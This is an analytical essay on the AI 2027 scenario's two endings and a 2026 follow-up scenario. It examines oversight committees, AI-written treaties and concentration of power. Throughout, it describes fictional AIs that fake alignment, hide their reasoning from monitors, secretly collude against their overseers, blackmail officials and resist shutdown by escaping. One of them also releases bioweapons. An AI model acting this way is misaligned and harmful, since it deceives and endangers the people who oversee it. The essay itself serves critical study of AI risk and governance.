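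The new committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop. Others say that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes adding safety training while continuing to use Agent-4 at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

If two of the six had voted the other way, the story would have continued into the race ending, in which the AI kills everyone. The rest of humanity could affect the decision only through the anger that followed the leak, which would not have happened if one employee had kept quiet.

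### An AI whose thoughts people can read

OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They ask frozen copies of the model from successive weeks the same questions about its research, and the copies contradict each other. The researchers find that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of models like itself and had hidden the method. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

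The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English. Its trainers never reward it for nice-looking thoughts, because that would teach it to write them, and they use software that rephrases its notes so that it can't hide messages in the wording. These restrictions make it less capable than Agent-4. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training was much the same as Agent-4's, but the researchers can see a plot forming and stop it.

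They then try many training methods and read the models' reasoning to find out which parts of the Spec the models have adopted. This gives them Safer-2, which is aligned and readable, by January 2028. Safer-3 arrives in February with a more powerful design that people can't read but Safer-2 can. Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April.

Harms warns that when researchers select hard for models that seem safe, they are still using what the field calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", which is training an AI on the signal they use to catch it misbehaving. Suppose that of 100 trial models, 10 are aligned, 85 are visibly misaligned, and 5 are misaligned but write reassuring thoughts. If researchers discard the 85, they are left with 15 models, a third of them deceptive. The selection helps a lot, since it raises the aligned share from a tenth to two-thirds. But the researchers can't find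 the last five by the same method, and if they go on to train thousands of models, they will probably produce more of that kind.

The doubt grows with each generation, because earlier models are used to judge whether later ones are safe. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety argument for Safer-4, and the alignment team knows it would learn of a mistake too late. Some members beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, and OpenBrain continues. The rest of the ending assumes that the training worked.

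### The merger

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. In November 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the rest of the American share is in small clusters or doing work that can't stop.

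Kokotajlo and Lifland think the merger is feasible because the leaders of the other companies cooperate. The leaders file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. This explains the leaders' consent better than that of their shareholders, who would lose assets worth many billions of dollars and receive no committee seats. The shareholders could sue even if the chief executives didn't.

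The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and its AI has no American rival left. In Rodriguez's summary in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything. After the merger in *AI 2027*, a single company's models decide almost everything in the United States.

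The Spec is vague about whose orders those models should follow, but it seems to put the company's leaders at the top, and a few members of the Oversight Committee fantasise about taking over the world. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland give these members motives that sound respectable. An executive tells himself that he has to act before the President secures the AIs' personal loyalty. The President thinks it's crazy for an unelected chief executive to control them. Each has some reason to fear the other, so even a member with no wish to rule has a motive to seize control first.

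In AI 2027, no member of the Oversight Committee tries to seize power. Some have scruples, and others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The AIs' readable reasoning also discourages a power grab, because researchers who can detect a misaligned thought can detect a secret loyalty too. Members who still want power decide to wait for an opportunity.

### Three rules and twelve members

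The committee then makes rules for itself. The full committee must now approve any change to the Spec, and under the Spec, the AIs must not help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AIs. Orders that the committee formally approves outrank orders from individual project leaders. Every member, with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all conversations with the models except those of ordinary consumers. In March 2028, the committee adds a symmetric access rule for the coming election, giving both major parties the same access to the AI.

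Suppose the committee has six executives and six officials, one of them the President, and OpenBrain's chief executive wants the next model to obey him alone. He would need the other eleven members to agree to write this into the Spec, and the AI should refuse to do it secretly. If he asks for advice on how to push the President's allies off the committee, the rule about the Spec doesn't apply, because he isn't trying to change any AI's goals. But the question is logged, and the other members' assistants will probably find it. If he asks for a campaign strategy for the candidate he favours, the other party can get an equally good one.

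Four members acting together would face the same rules. They could meet at somebody's house and leave no log, but they would then have to plot without the AI's help against colleagues who could ask Safer-3 what was going on. They would be much more dangerous if one of them ran the computer systems, since the logs contain only what those systems record.

Eight members could do a good deal more, but whether they could change the Spec depends on what sign-off from the "full" committee means. They couldn't if all twelve have to agree, but they could if it means a vote of the whole body, like the one that stopped Agent-4, where seven are enough. Even if changing the Spec takes all twelve, a majority could still give orders, since nothing in *AI 2027* requires formal approval of an order to be unanimous. The eight could have the AI draw up a plan to discredit the other four, who would see it in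 the logs but might have no remedy except to tell Congress or the press. The eight might also be able to vote to close the logs or to cut off the opposition party, because the committee made both of those rules itself.

The rules protect the committee's twelve members from one another, but they protect the public only while the members disagree, because none of the rules would stop all twelve acting together.

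The stricter reading makes the AI hard to seize, but it also gives each member a veto over improvements, including handing over control of the AI. If eleven members wanted a clause that put Congress at the top of the chain of command, the twelfth could block it.

Someone also has to read the logs. By February 2028, OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human speed, doing as much thinking as 30 million people. No member's staff could follow even a small part of that, so they would have to ask AI assistants to look for suspicious passages. A member who feared that a colleague had corrupted Safer-3 would be unwise to use it for this. Safer-2, which people can still understand, would be a better choice if it could keep up.

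### From adviser to administrator

Safer-3 is better than top experts at nearly every mental task. Its greatest strength is AI research, but it is also superhuman at giving advice. OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions past it, and the President asks it about geopolitics. It offers them three strategies towards China: do nothing and fall behind, race to win outright, or make a deal. It thinks more time would let it reduce the risk of losing control of its successors. Safer-3's role is only advisory. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President rejects the more cautious option and decides to try to win.

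After that, people make fewer of the decisions. By June, Safer-4 advises officials through earpieces at a summit with China, and the AIs on both sides steer the talks that lead to a treaty. In October, copies of Safer-4 manage the economic transition for the government so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to machines. Other copies help the Food and Drug Administration approve cures at unprecedented speed. All these copies are administrators working under human orders, though probably no human would know enough about the whole transition to give different ones.

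Much of this depends on the public's goodwill, which the AI also works to increase. In May 2028, the government announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in a note that nobody tells the public about these instructions. A woman who asks the model whether she should worry about losing her job to it would have no way to know that it had been told to improve her opinion of AI. Opinion polls after May therefore partly measure how well the model follows its instructions.

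In 2029, almost everyone has a superintelligent adviser on a smartphone, which tries to answer honestly except on certain topics that the story doesn't list. The government also has a superintelligent surveillance system that "some would call dystopian", but it mostly confines itself to real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over much of the possible dissent. The same cameras and models could identify everyone who had attended an opposition rally, and the system leaves those people alone only because whoever commands it has so far wanted it to.

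### The election of 2028

The Vice President runs to succeed the President while OpenBrain's net approval rating is about -20%. The committee's members support different candidates, and because the AI's logs are open, none of them can get campaign advice from it in secret. Some argue that a sitting government should be free to ask the AI which policies people want, because the answers help the public as well as the government's election chances. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's rivals. The committee agrees to give the candidates equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise make the favoritism public.

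Equal access to advice helps the side in office more, because it can act on the advice. If both campaigns ask how to win over voters who fear a war, only the government can sign a treaty rather than promise one. In AI 2027, the Vice President trails badly in March. By September, the government has released more information, slowed the arms build-up and made peace with China, and he leads by five points. Over the summer, the public model also makes people feel better about the technology his administration pushed forward.

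The logs create a second imbalance. If they cover the campaigns' conversations with the AI, the President and his allies on the committee can read every question the challenger's team has asked about the Vice President's weaknesses. The opposition has few supporters on the committee who could read the Vice President's campaign logs in return. Exempting campaigns from the logs would fix this, but it would let a committee member who worked with a campaign use the AI in private. The rule also covers only the two major parties, so an independent who ran on closing OpenBrain would get no help.

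At town halls, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4, without mentioning the President or the heads of the technology companies. His opponent says Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, which mostly satisfies people. He wins easily, but the voters' consent is based on a misleading account of who is in charge.

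If the challenger had won, the new president could have replaced the six officials on the committee of twelve, but the six executives would have kept their seats. If changes to the Spec need every signature, any one of the executives could have stopped the new president from keeping a campaign promise to put Congress in control.

### "So who rules the future?"

The committee has the hard power but mostly leaves democratic politics alone, and *AI 2027* argues that this can't last. People will realise how much power the committee has and demand it back, and the members will then either give it up or use the AI to subvert democracy. If they subvert democracy, they could probably lock in their power indefinitely.

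Kokotajlo and Lifland expect people to find out because AI will be cheap enough for anyone to use it to investigate who runs the country. But the committee controls the leading AI, and the adviser on everyone's phone already avoids certain topics. If the committee is one of them, the demand might never come. A third outcome then seems possible, in which nobody challenges the committee and it keeps powers that it rarely uses. British monarchs can still refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708. They lost that power in practice because they needed Parliament's money and soldiers. The committee would have robots and tax revenue from AI, so its powers could go unused for fifty years and still work.

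The Oversight Committee could give up control of the AI if some of its members want power to be widely shared. If others plot against democracy, these members can warn the press or Congress, and Congress can demand control. A divided committee can't use the AIs for one side alone, so Congress would have real influence, and some committee members would be unwilling to defend the undemocratic side in public. Congress is also larger than the committee, so it is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. Control might then pass back to the public, since members of Congress who opposed a seizure of power could delay it until the next election.

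The possibility of whistleblowers is probably the strongest part of this argument. If each of twelve members had a 10% chance of refusing to keep the secret, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about 28%, and with twenty members it would fall to about 12%. Their staff can also read the logs and might talk. A leak is less likely if the plotters first remove the colleagues they trust least. The point about a divided committee is weaker, because it assumes that the AIs do nothing while the members disagree. If seven votes are enough to approve an order, a committee that splits seven to five can still command the AIs.

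AI 2027 also gives reasons why committee members might seize power. Some powerful people have no moral objection to it. Others have done illegal or unethical things to gain their positions, and may fear that superintelligent investigators would expose them in a more open system. This fear could motivate even people who have no great wish to rule, but amnesty is a known remedy. Spain's 1977 amnesty law, passed during its return to democracy, protected officials of the old regime as well as its opponents. Congress could offer committee members something similar. This would leave some wrongdoing unpunished, and it would work only if members trusted Congress to keep its promise.

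The last reason is that the AI might make it easy to seize power. A plot with an even chance of success has little appeal for someone already on the committee, because he would lose everything if it failed. Safer-∞, the story's constantly improving model of 2029, might find a plan with hardly any risk. The plan might need no violence, and might even keep elections going while steering opinion so that the public always agrees with the committee. A Spec that told the AI to refuse such help would remove the temptation, but the one in the story explicitly forbids only help with unapproved changes to AI goals.

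The team thinks the struggle was most likely over by 2028. Safer-4 could already foresee all this, so by 2030 the members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if outsiders don't. But a member benefits from its foresight only if he asks, and the others can read his question, so the first to ask might start the struggle early or make everyone afraid to ask. In the story, the members discuss related questions with Safer-3, including whether they need safeguards against their own desire for power, and then mostly avoid answering them because they have more pressing matters. A quick seizure of power could well be over by the end of 2028, but a surrender of power would take longer because Congress would first have to learn what the committee does and agree on a replacement.

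The fair election doesn't prove that the committee plans to give up power. A committee that planned to keep power might also allow one, because rigging it would risk exposure and the executives would keep their seats whoever won. Suppose such a committee would hold a fair election 60% of the time, and one that planned to give up power would do so 90% of the time. An observer who began by thinking the two plans equally likely should put the chance that the committee plans to give up power at only 60% after a fair election.

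### Criticism of the ending and the team's replies

Harms thinks only the race ending is realistic and that the slowdown ending has "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He finds an Oversight Committee plausible but doesn't see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders used to managing people would look for better oversight, not a different kind of mind. He also calls the calm election "hopium". He expects that Trump would try for a third term if AI were going well and the government were this involved, and that this would either break up the cooperation or lead him to have the AIs do what was necessary to re-elect him.

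The first of these doubts isn't fatal, since the vote to slow down needed only six people out of ten. The second is more serious, because the election rule works only if a majority of the committee will stand up to a president who sits among them, appointed several of them, and commands the armed forces. *AI 2027* gives them two reasons to do so, idealism and the threat of exposure, but the threat would disappear if the president didn't mind being exposed.

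Harms also expects that Agent-4 would escape from its data centre before anyone could shut it down, because it would have read *AI 2027* and would know what was coming. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for an escape but thought the risk of detection made it a poor choice for the AI. The AI Futures Project later gave the idea much more weight. In 2026 it published a second scenario on its blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which starts from the view that Agent-4 might well not "go down without a fight" and gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind.

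In this version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. American officials have Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its records, so the results are ambiguous, but the White House concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders its shutdown. The United States falls behind China for the first time. The President again uses the Defense Production Act, this time to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to the company that makes Elara-3, and sets up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. By then Agent-4 has smuggled out more copies of itself, and it offers its services to dozens of governments.

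A committee of this kind appears in both stories, although a different company wins in each. This is only modest evidence that a government in such a crisis would create one, because the same group shaped both scenarios and would tend to propose the same solution.

The second scenario also partly answers a complaint that Sergey made in *LessDoom* the day after *AI 2027* came out. He objected that a reader who sees one ending with abundance and another in which everybody dies will ignore the disclaimers and take the first as policy advice. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, so the misreading could have spread widely. Sergey thought *AI 2027* should have included a third ending, in which the Americans slow down and the Chinese companies win. He was too harsh in claiming that the endings ignore the downside of slowing down, since OpenBrain does lose its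 lead and recovers it only because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. But the story never shows that advantage failing. A commenter replied that an American slowdown might give China room to slow down too.

Sergey also wanted many different AIs of the same generation, so that some could watch the others and report to people. The merger closes the projects that might have built them. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2025) makes a related objection in *My response to AI 2027*, arguing that the scenario lets the leading AI's abilities grow enormously while everybody else's stay about the same. He is writing mainly about the race ending, in which people have no defence against the AI. The slowdown ending partly explains the gap, since the government has shut the other American projects and gives the public only a smaller model. His argument still bears on how long the committee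 could keep power. If ordinary people had AI nearly as good as the committee's, they could investigate the committee, organise against it and perhaps defend themselves, so a committee that meant to rule would have to keep them from getting such AI.

The team has since published a plan that it does recommend. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China as part of a deal among all the major powers. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Several companies in several countries would build up their AI slowly, whereas in *AI 2027* the American projects merge into one. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses how the plan deals with concentrated power.

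## AI 2027: the treaty the AIs negotiate and the world government of 2030

While the Oversight Committee works out who may command the American AI, it must also deal with a Chinese rival. By December 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability, and neither can gain an advantage by hacking the other. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, which now matters more because AIs do all the research in both countries and brilliant Chinese engineers can no longer make up the difference. China's leaders want both countries to slow down, and they are considering war if the United States refuses. In 2028 the two countries sign a treaty that their AIs wrote, and the Chinese leaders don't know what it really contains.

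### Racing to win

Diplomats consider pausing AI development, merging the two research programmes, or setting up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any of these would require a way to detect cheating, and *AI 2027* considers four. Spies might miss a hidden server. Inspectors could easily confirm that chips are switched off, but this would be extremely costly, and each side would assume that the other had secretly kept a few running. If 5% of the chips were hidden, research could continue at about 5% of its old speed, which would matter little over one year but a lot over ten. Devices attached to the chips could report what they are computing, provided that each country helped to design and install the other's. AI might also make reliable lie detectors possible, though politicians are reluctant to be tested with them.

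The engineers think the chip devices would work. Neither government is convinced, and neither wants to appear to give in, so both do nothing.

In February 2028, the President picks the most aggressive of Safer-3's three strategies, "We win, they lose", although Safer-3 has warned that China might see defeat coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one. The President hopes that China won't fight, and that if it does, he can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. DeepCent's AI is making similar arguments to Beijing. OpenBrain creates a superintelligence in April, after the Vice President has told primary voters that the administration prevented the company from creating a dangerous one.

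At the June summit, where Safer-4 advises the Americans, the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to a new model, DeepCent-2. Safer-4 strongly suspects DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans offer to prove it if China hands over the model, but the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans supply tests that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the talks get no further.

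The Chinese had been fairly careful. They didn't accept a rival's word or let DeepCent-2 evaluate itself. They could have rerun the tests on isolated machines that DeepCent-2 had never touched, but they were behind in a race and liked the result they had.

### A bargain that Beijing doesn't know about

In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling its owners. *AI 2027* suggests in a note that DeepCent-2 might use euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand but that DeepCent-2 could later deny were a message. DeepCent-2 admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants to gather power and computing capacity, do research forever and gradually settle the stars, and it considers the Chinese population an annoyance. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked and that it intends to help Americans and their allies fill the universe with colonies.

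Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 then divide the resources in space, and Safer-4 gets most of them because its side is stronger. Safer-4 can do nearly anything it likes on Earth, and DeepCent-2 will accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in exchange for a few more percent of space. The two AIs also write a peace treaty for the public, which the scenario calls a decoy. It gives both countries practically everything they have asked for.

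Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. Safer-4 behaves as an aligned AI should, at least towards the people at the top of its chain of command. The White House now knows that the AI running much of China is hostile to the country, but it can't easily convince Beijing. American officials could testify to this under an AI lie detector, but the Chinese wouldn't trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could tamper with a Chinese one.

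Both governments sign. The American officials who know about the bargain give informed consent, but the Chinese leaders believe they are agreeing to different terms. The public in both countries knows only about the decoy. The story mentions no Senate vote, although the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents often avoid this step by making executive agreements instead. Americans are delighted with the peace, and they elect the Vice President in November partly because of a treaty whose main terms they don't know.

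### How the treaty binds

A government can usually leave a treaty that has become inconvenient. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Each side therefore has to worry that the other will leave at the worst moment. The two AIs don't trust each other at all and have the same worry. Their solution has three parts.

1. **A new AI.** Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 jointly design Consensus-1. Its overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, and this takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it.
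2. **New chips.** Factories switch to tamper-evident chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty.
3. **Replacement in step.** Both countries swap their old chips for new ones at the same rate, under international monitoring. If the United States finished first, it would have given up its ability to back out while China still had the choice.

Secretly, Consensus-1 also enforces the division of space, so a government that installs it to keep the peace installs the other bargain too.

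The scheme can work even if some old chips are never found. Suppose that military strength depends only on chips, that each country has 100 units, and that both have replaced 30%. A government that broke the treaty would have 70 units against the other country's 100 and its own 30 new ones, which would be enforcing the treaty. Once a large majority of the chips are new, hidden data centres would be little help, because most of the country's own machines would be searching for them. A government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat those machines.

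The 30% example, from an appendix to *AI 2027*, works well for two equal powers but less well for the two in the story. If the United States has 100 units and China 20, the Americans could break the treaty at the 30% mark with 70 units against 50. The two sides would be even at 40%, and the treaty would hold back the stronger country only beyond that point. China would face hopeless odds if it broke the treaty, even on the first day. This is probably why the plan depends on a supermajority, and China therefore takes nearly all the risk in the early months. Both governments can reduce the risk by replacing the most important chips first, as the AI Futures Project points out in a note. By October, the new chips are still only "a significant minority".

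The idea behind the scheme is good. If engineers can reliably align a superintelligence to a Spec, they can align one to a treaty, and two hostile governments could then make promises that neither can break. That would be useful for much more than AI. But each government has to be sure that the new AI follows the text they signed, and each relies on its own AI to check. China's AI is lying, so a scheme that was supposed to let the countries cooperate without trusting each other has made China's trust in its own AI far more important.

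An honest mistake would also be hard to correct if the two governments can't amend the treaty. Suppose the treaty limits how many large rockets each country may launch, and in 2041 astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth. If the governments can amend the treaty together, they can quickly raise the limit. If they can't, Consensus-1 would refuse to allow more launches even if both presidents ordered it to. The story doesn't mention an amendment clause. Consensus-1 has the clearest binding role in any of these scenarios, and whether people could ever change its instructions depends on treaty terms that two AIs drafted.

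### The coup in China and the world government

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and Party leaders conclude that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them. The protests turn into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by elections. The American and Chinese AIs had been planning this for years.

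China signed the treaty to protect itself from the United States, but the treaty ends with the removal of the Chinese government. The enforcer does nothing to stop this because the treaty's secret terms allow it. China made the mistake of accepting an enforcer whose real instructions it couldn't read.

Many Chinese people would presumably be glad, since the protesters want democracy and they gain a vote. But *AI 2027* doesn't say how many would have marched if superintelligent AIs had not spent years preparing for the protests. The same AIs could also arrange widespread protests and paralyse the police in a democracy whose voters had merely elected a government that Washington disliked. *AI 2027* says that similar events happen in other countries but doesn't name them.

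Other disputes fade or end in America's favour, and countries join a highly federalised world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. "Federalised" suggests that members keep their own parliaments and run their own schools, but they would have much less say over the use of force. If the new Chinese parliament voted in 2032 to build an independent military AI, for example, factories would no longer be making chips that could run it.

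Most of the world, including Russia and Europe, has no seat at the talks. In early 2028, Russia had hinted at countermeasures, some Europeans had called for an AI programme of their own, and governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East had watched uneasily as they lost influence. By 2029, basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries, so these governments have a good reason to accept the result. Refusing would also be hard, because joining is the only way left to influence a power that can overthrow governments without firing a shot.

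If the Oversight Committee still controls the AIs by then, it also controls the world government. A farmer in Kenya would be governed by a dozen or so Americans, about half of whom had never stood for election. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the team's later Plan A, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power". The second description fits the hopeful ending well if the committee keeps control, but less well if it passes control to Congress.

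### The race ending

The other ending begins when the committee instead votes 6–4 in October 2027 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 gains power by being useful. By the end of 2027, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. To them, losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It passes messages between politicians who might help each other and slightly slants its advice. It mostly follows the rules, and does something nefarious, such as blackmailing a stubborn official, only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. By the middle of 2028, it still needs permission for major decisions, but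 the people in charge almost always approve its recommendations.

Agent-5 warns Washington that China is building terrifying weapons, and DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, gives Beijing the same warning about America. Generals on both sides overcome their discomfort and let the AIs run more of the military. DeepCent-2 infers that Agent-5 is misaligned because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. The two AIs agree to work together against the humans.

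In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as the Americans ceremoniously replace their old model. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two misaligned AIs that designed it, and no rival is left to oppose it.

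Consensus-1 then waits, because a few years' delay matters very little to an AI that plans to settle the galaxy, and acting early might give people a chance to stop it. Meanwhile people have cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income, and they trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

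### What anyone could have seen

Readers can easily tell the two stories apart because they know what the AIs want. People living in the stories would see something like this.

| Period | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027, the public | The President and OpenBrain's chief executive promise to take safety very seriously | OpenBrain promises extra safety measures |
| Late 2027, the committee | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read | Agent-4 stays in use, and tests of its more powerful successor look reassuring |
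| 2028, safety evidence | AIs write most of the tests and safety arguments, which seem to check out | AIs write the safety arguments, which seem convincing |
| 2028, the economy | Machines take jobs, growth soars and displaced workers are happy | The same |
| The treaty | In July 2028, both governments agree to a peace treaty and begin installing Consensus-1 | In 2029, both governments agree to a peace treaty and install Consensus-1 |
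| 2029 | Cures, basic income and an end to poverty | Cures, basic income and an end to poverty |
| Early 2030 | Protests, a bloodless coup and elections in China | Factories and solar panels spread into land where people live |
| Later in 2030 | Countries join a world government | Nearly everyone dies |

At least one similarity between the two endings is deliberate. *AI 2027* describes how smoothly the AI manages job losses in almost the same words in both, calling the AI Safer-4 in one and Agent-5 in the other.

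The only strong evidence about whether the AIs are aligned comes from late 2027 and January 2028. In the slowdown ending, the committee sees researchers catch Agent-4 lying and read its successor's reasoning in plain English. In the race ending, it sees the warning signs disappear after a few quick fixes. An official who joined the government in May 2028 would have to rely on the people who made the decision to tell her what had happened six months earlier.

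She might look for bias in the AI's advice, since Agent-5 arguably plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. This would be a weak test because she could also find some bias in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain has told the public version of Safer-4 to make people feel better about AI. Critics of Agent-5 have only circumstantial evidence, and the public remembers that their earlier predictions of AI-made plagues and stock market crashes never came true.

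Beijing's position in the slowdown ending is even closer to the race ending. Chinese officials have an AI adviser they trust, reassuring test results and a generous peace treaty, as the Americans do under Agent-5 in the race ending. The officials lose their government, and the Americans are killed. Neither group could have told from the treaty which AI had written it in good faith.

### When the AI fights back

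Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later called it a flaw of the slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and thought that it would probably find some way to resist. Agent-4 does resist in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from the start of 2026. Steven, the main author, wrote it during a research programme for people entering alignment, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

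After its escape, Agent-4 leaks copies of itself onto file-sharing sites and underground forums on 5 November 2027. It tells governments that the Americans shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions against anyone who runs it and offers countries that accept inspections a share of 15% of its AI computing power. More than a dozen countries refuse, including India, Brazil and Russia. The closest American allies get votes on the Oversight Committee, but only on decisions that could give the United States a decisive advantage.

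Agent-4 and China's Deep-2 gain control of weapons in many countries and help terrorist groups begin making viruses. In December, an Iranian drone swarm attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped the attack would start a war, but the United States responds with restraint, so they offer Elara-3, the aligned American AI, a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe. AI Futures Project gives the final division as 50% of space for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4 and 25% for Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies.

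Measured only by shares of space, this looks like a poor bargain. A few weeks earlier, Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and a 90% chance of keeping everything is worth 3.6 times as much as a guaranteed quarter. Elara-3 accepts partly because even a failed takeover would kill a great many people, and partly because, like the people it represents, it would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. Most people alive in 2027 would probably make the same choice, since none of them expected any share of space, though their descendants might disagree.

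Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, while other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty. The division of space stays secret from everyone below the highest levels of the American government. The allies with votes on the committee don't hear about it either, although it seems to be exactly the kind of decision they had been promised a vote on.

The treaty is more painful here because nobody has enough of the new chips. For the first months of 2028, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. They also watch their populations closely for secret laboratories, and hope that less than 5% of the total computing power is hidden. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips, and a speed limit on AI progress has replaced the ban. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps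 to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog asked why other countries would sign when they didn't know about Consensus-1 and couldn't see why the Americans were giving up their lead. The same commenter pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to reveal their hidden weapons to make a credible threat. Another argued that the human overseers of such a complex system cannot audit its decisions and "can only ratify them". According to Steven, leaders sign because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, are easily fooled by AIs far cleverer than they are, and have few alternatives to war. Signatures obtained this way carry very little authority.

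Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said such things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. Steven was surprised that his ending was so like the original. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, and ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether this was a fact about the world or a limit of his imagination, since he had borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. The problems with the second draft are more worrying, because most people would prefer a treaty that served many nations.

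### Would everyone really die?

Vitalik Buterin objects that only the leading AI grows much stronger in the scenario, which matters most for the last step of the race ending. He agrees that many of the defences he proposes would be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world, but *AI 2027* isn't set in today's world. He considers biological weapons, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that human defeat isn't "a slam-dunk" for any of them.

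If, for example, every railway station had a cheap sensor by 2030 that could detect an unfamiliar virus within a day, a pathogen could not spread unnoticed for weeks. Consensus-1, which waits until it is almost sure of winning, might then never attack. This would help only if someone other than Consensus-1 designed and ran the sensors. In the race ending, the best AIs on both sides have already joined forces against people, and they could supply sensors that ignored the virus they planned to release.

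His argument therefore depends on people having strong AI outside the alliance, but the treaty removes that AI. If the new chips run only Consensus-1, a city that wanted an independent check on its sensors would have no other AI to use. The same is true in the slowdown ending, where Consensus-1 works as its designers intended. The chips that make the treaty hard to break would also leave people nearly defenceless if Consensus-1 turned out to be misaligned.

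AI 2027 had already partly addressed persuasion in an appendix, which says that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already wanted to believe that it was safe. A tool that helped a senator spot manipulation wouldn't change much if she didn't want to use it.

Kokotajlo (2025) copied Buterin's essay onto LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* so that he could annotate it. According to a reader's alternative scenario, *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, he agreed that people could build more defensive technology if AI took longer to arrive than *AI 2027* predicts, and he challenged Buterin to write his own version. Much of their disagreement is therefore about time. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 appears in November 2027, and people lose their last plausible chance of controlling the future about a month later. If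 people had ten years to put up the sensors, and had chips that could run more than one AI, they would be much harder to kill.

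## The cases compared: routes, holders of power and consent

AI gains a role in government in all eight scenarios, but who can command it varies from every citizen to no one.

| Case | Route | Highest role the AI reaches | Who can command it | Consent | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing Counsel | Proven competence, slow delegation | Advisory | Each person, for their own advisers | Each person chooses whether to take the advice | Yes, one person at a time |
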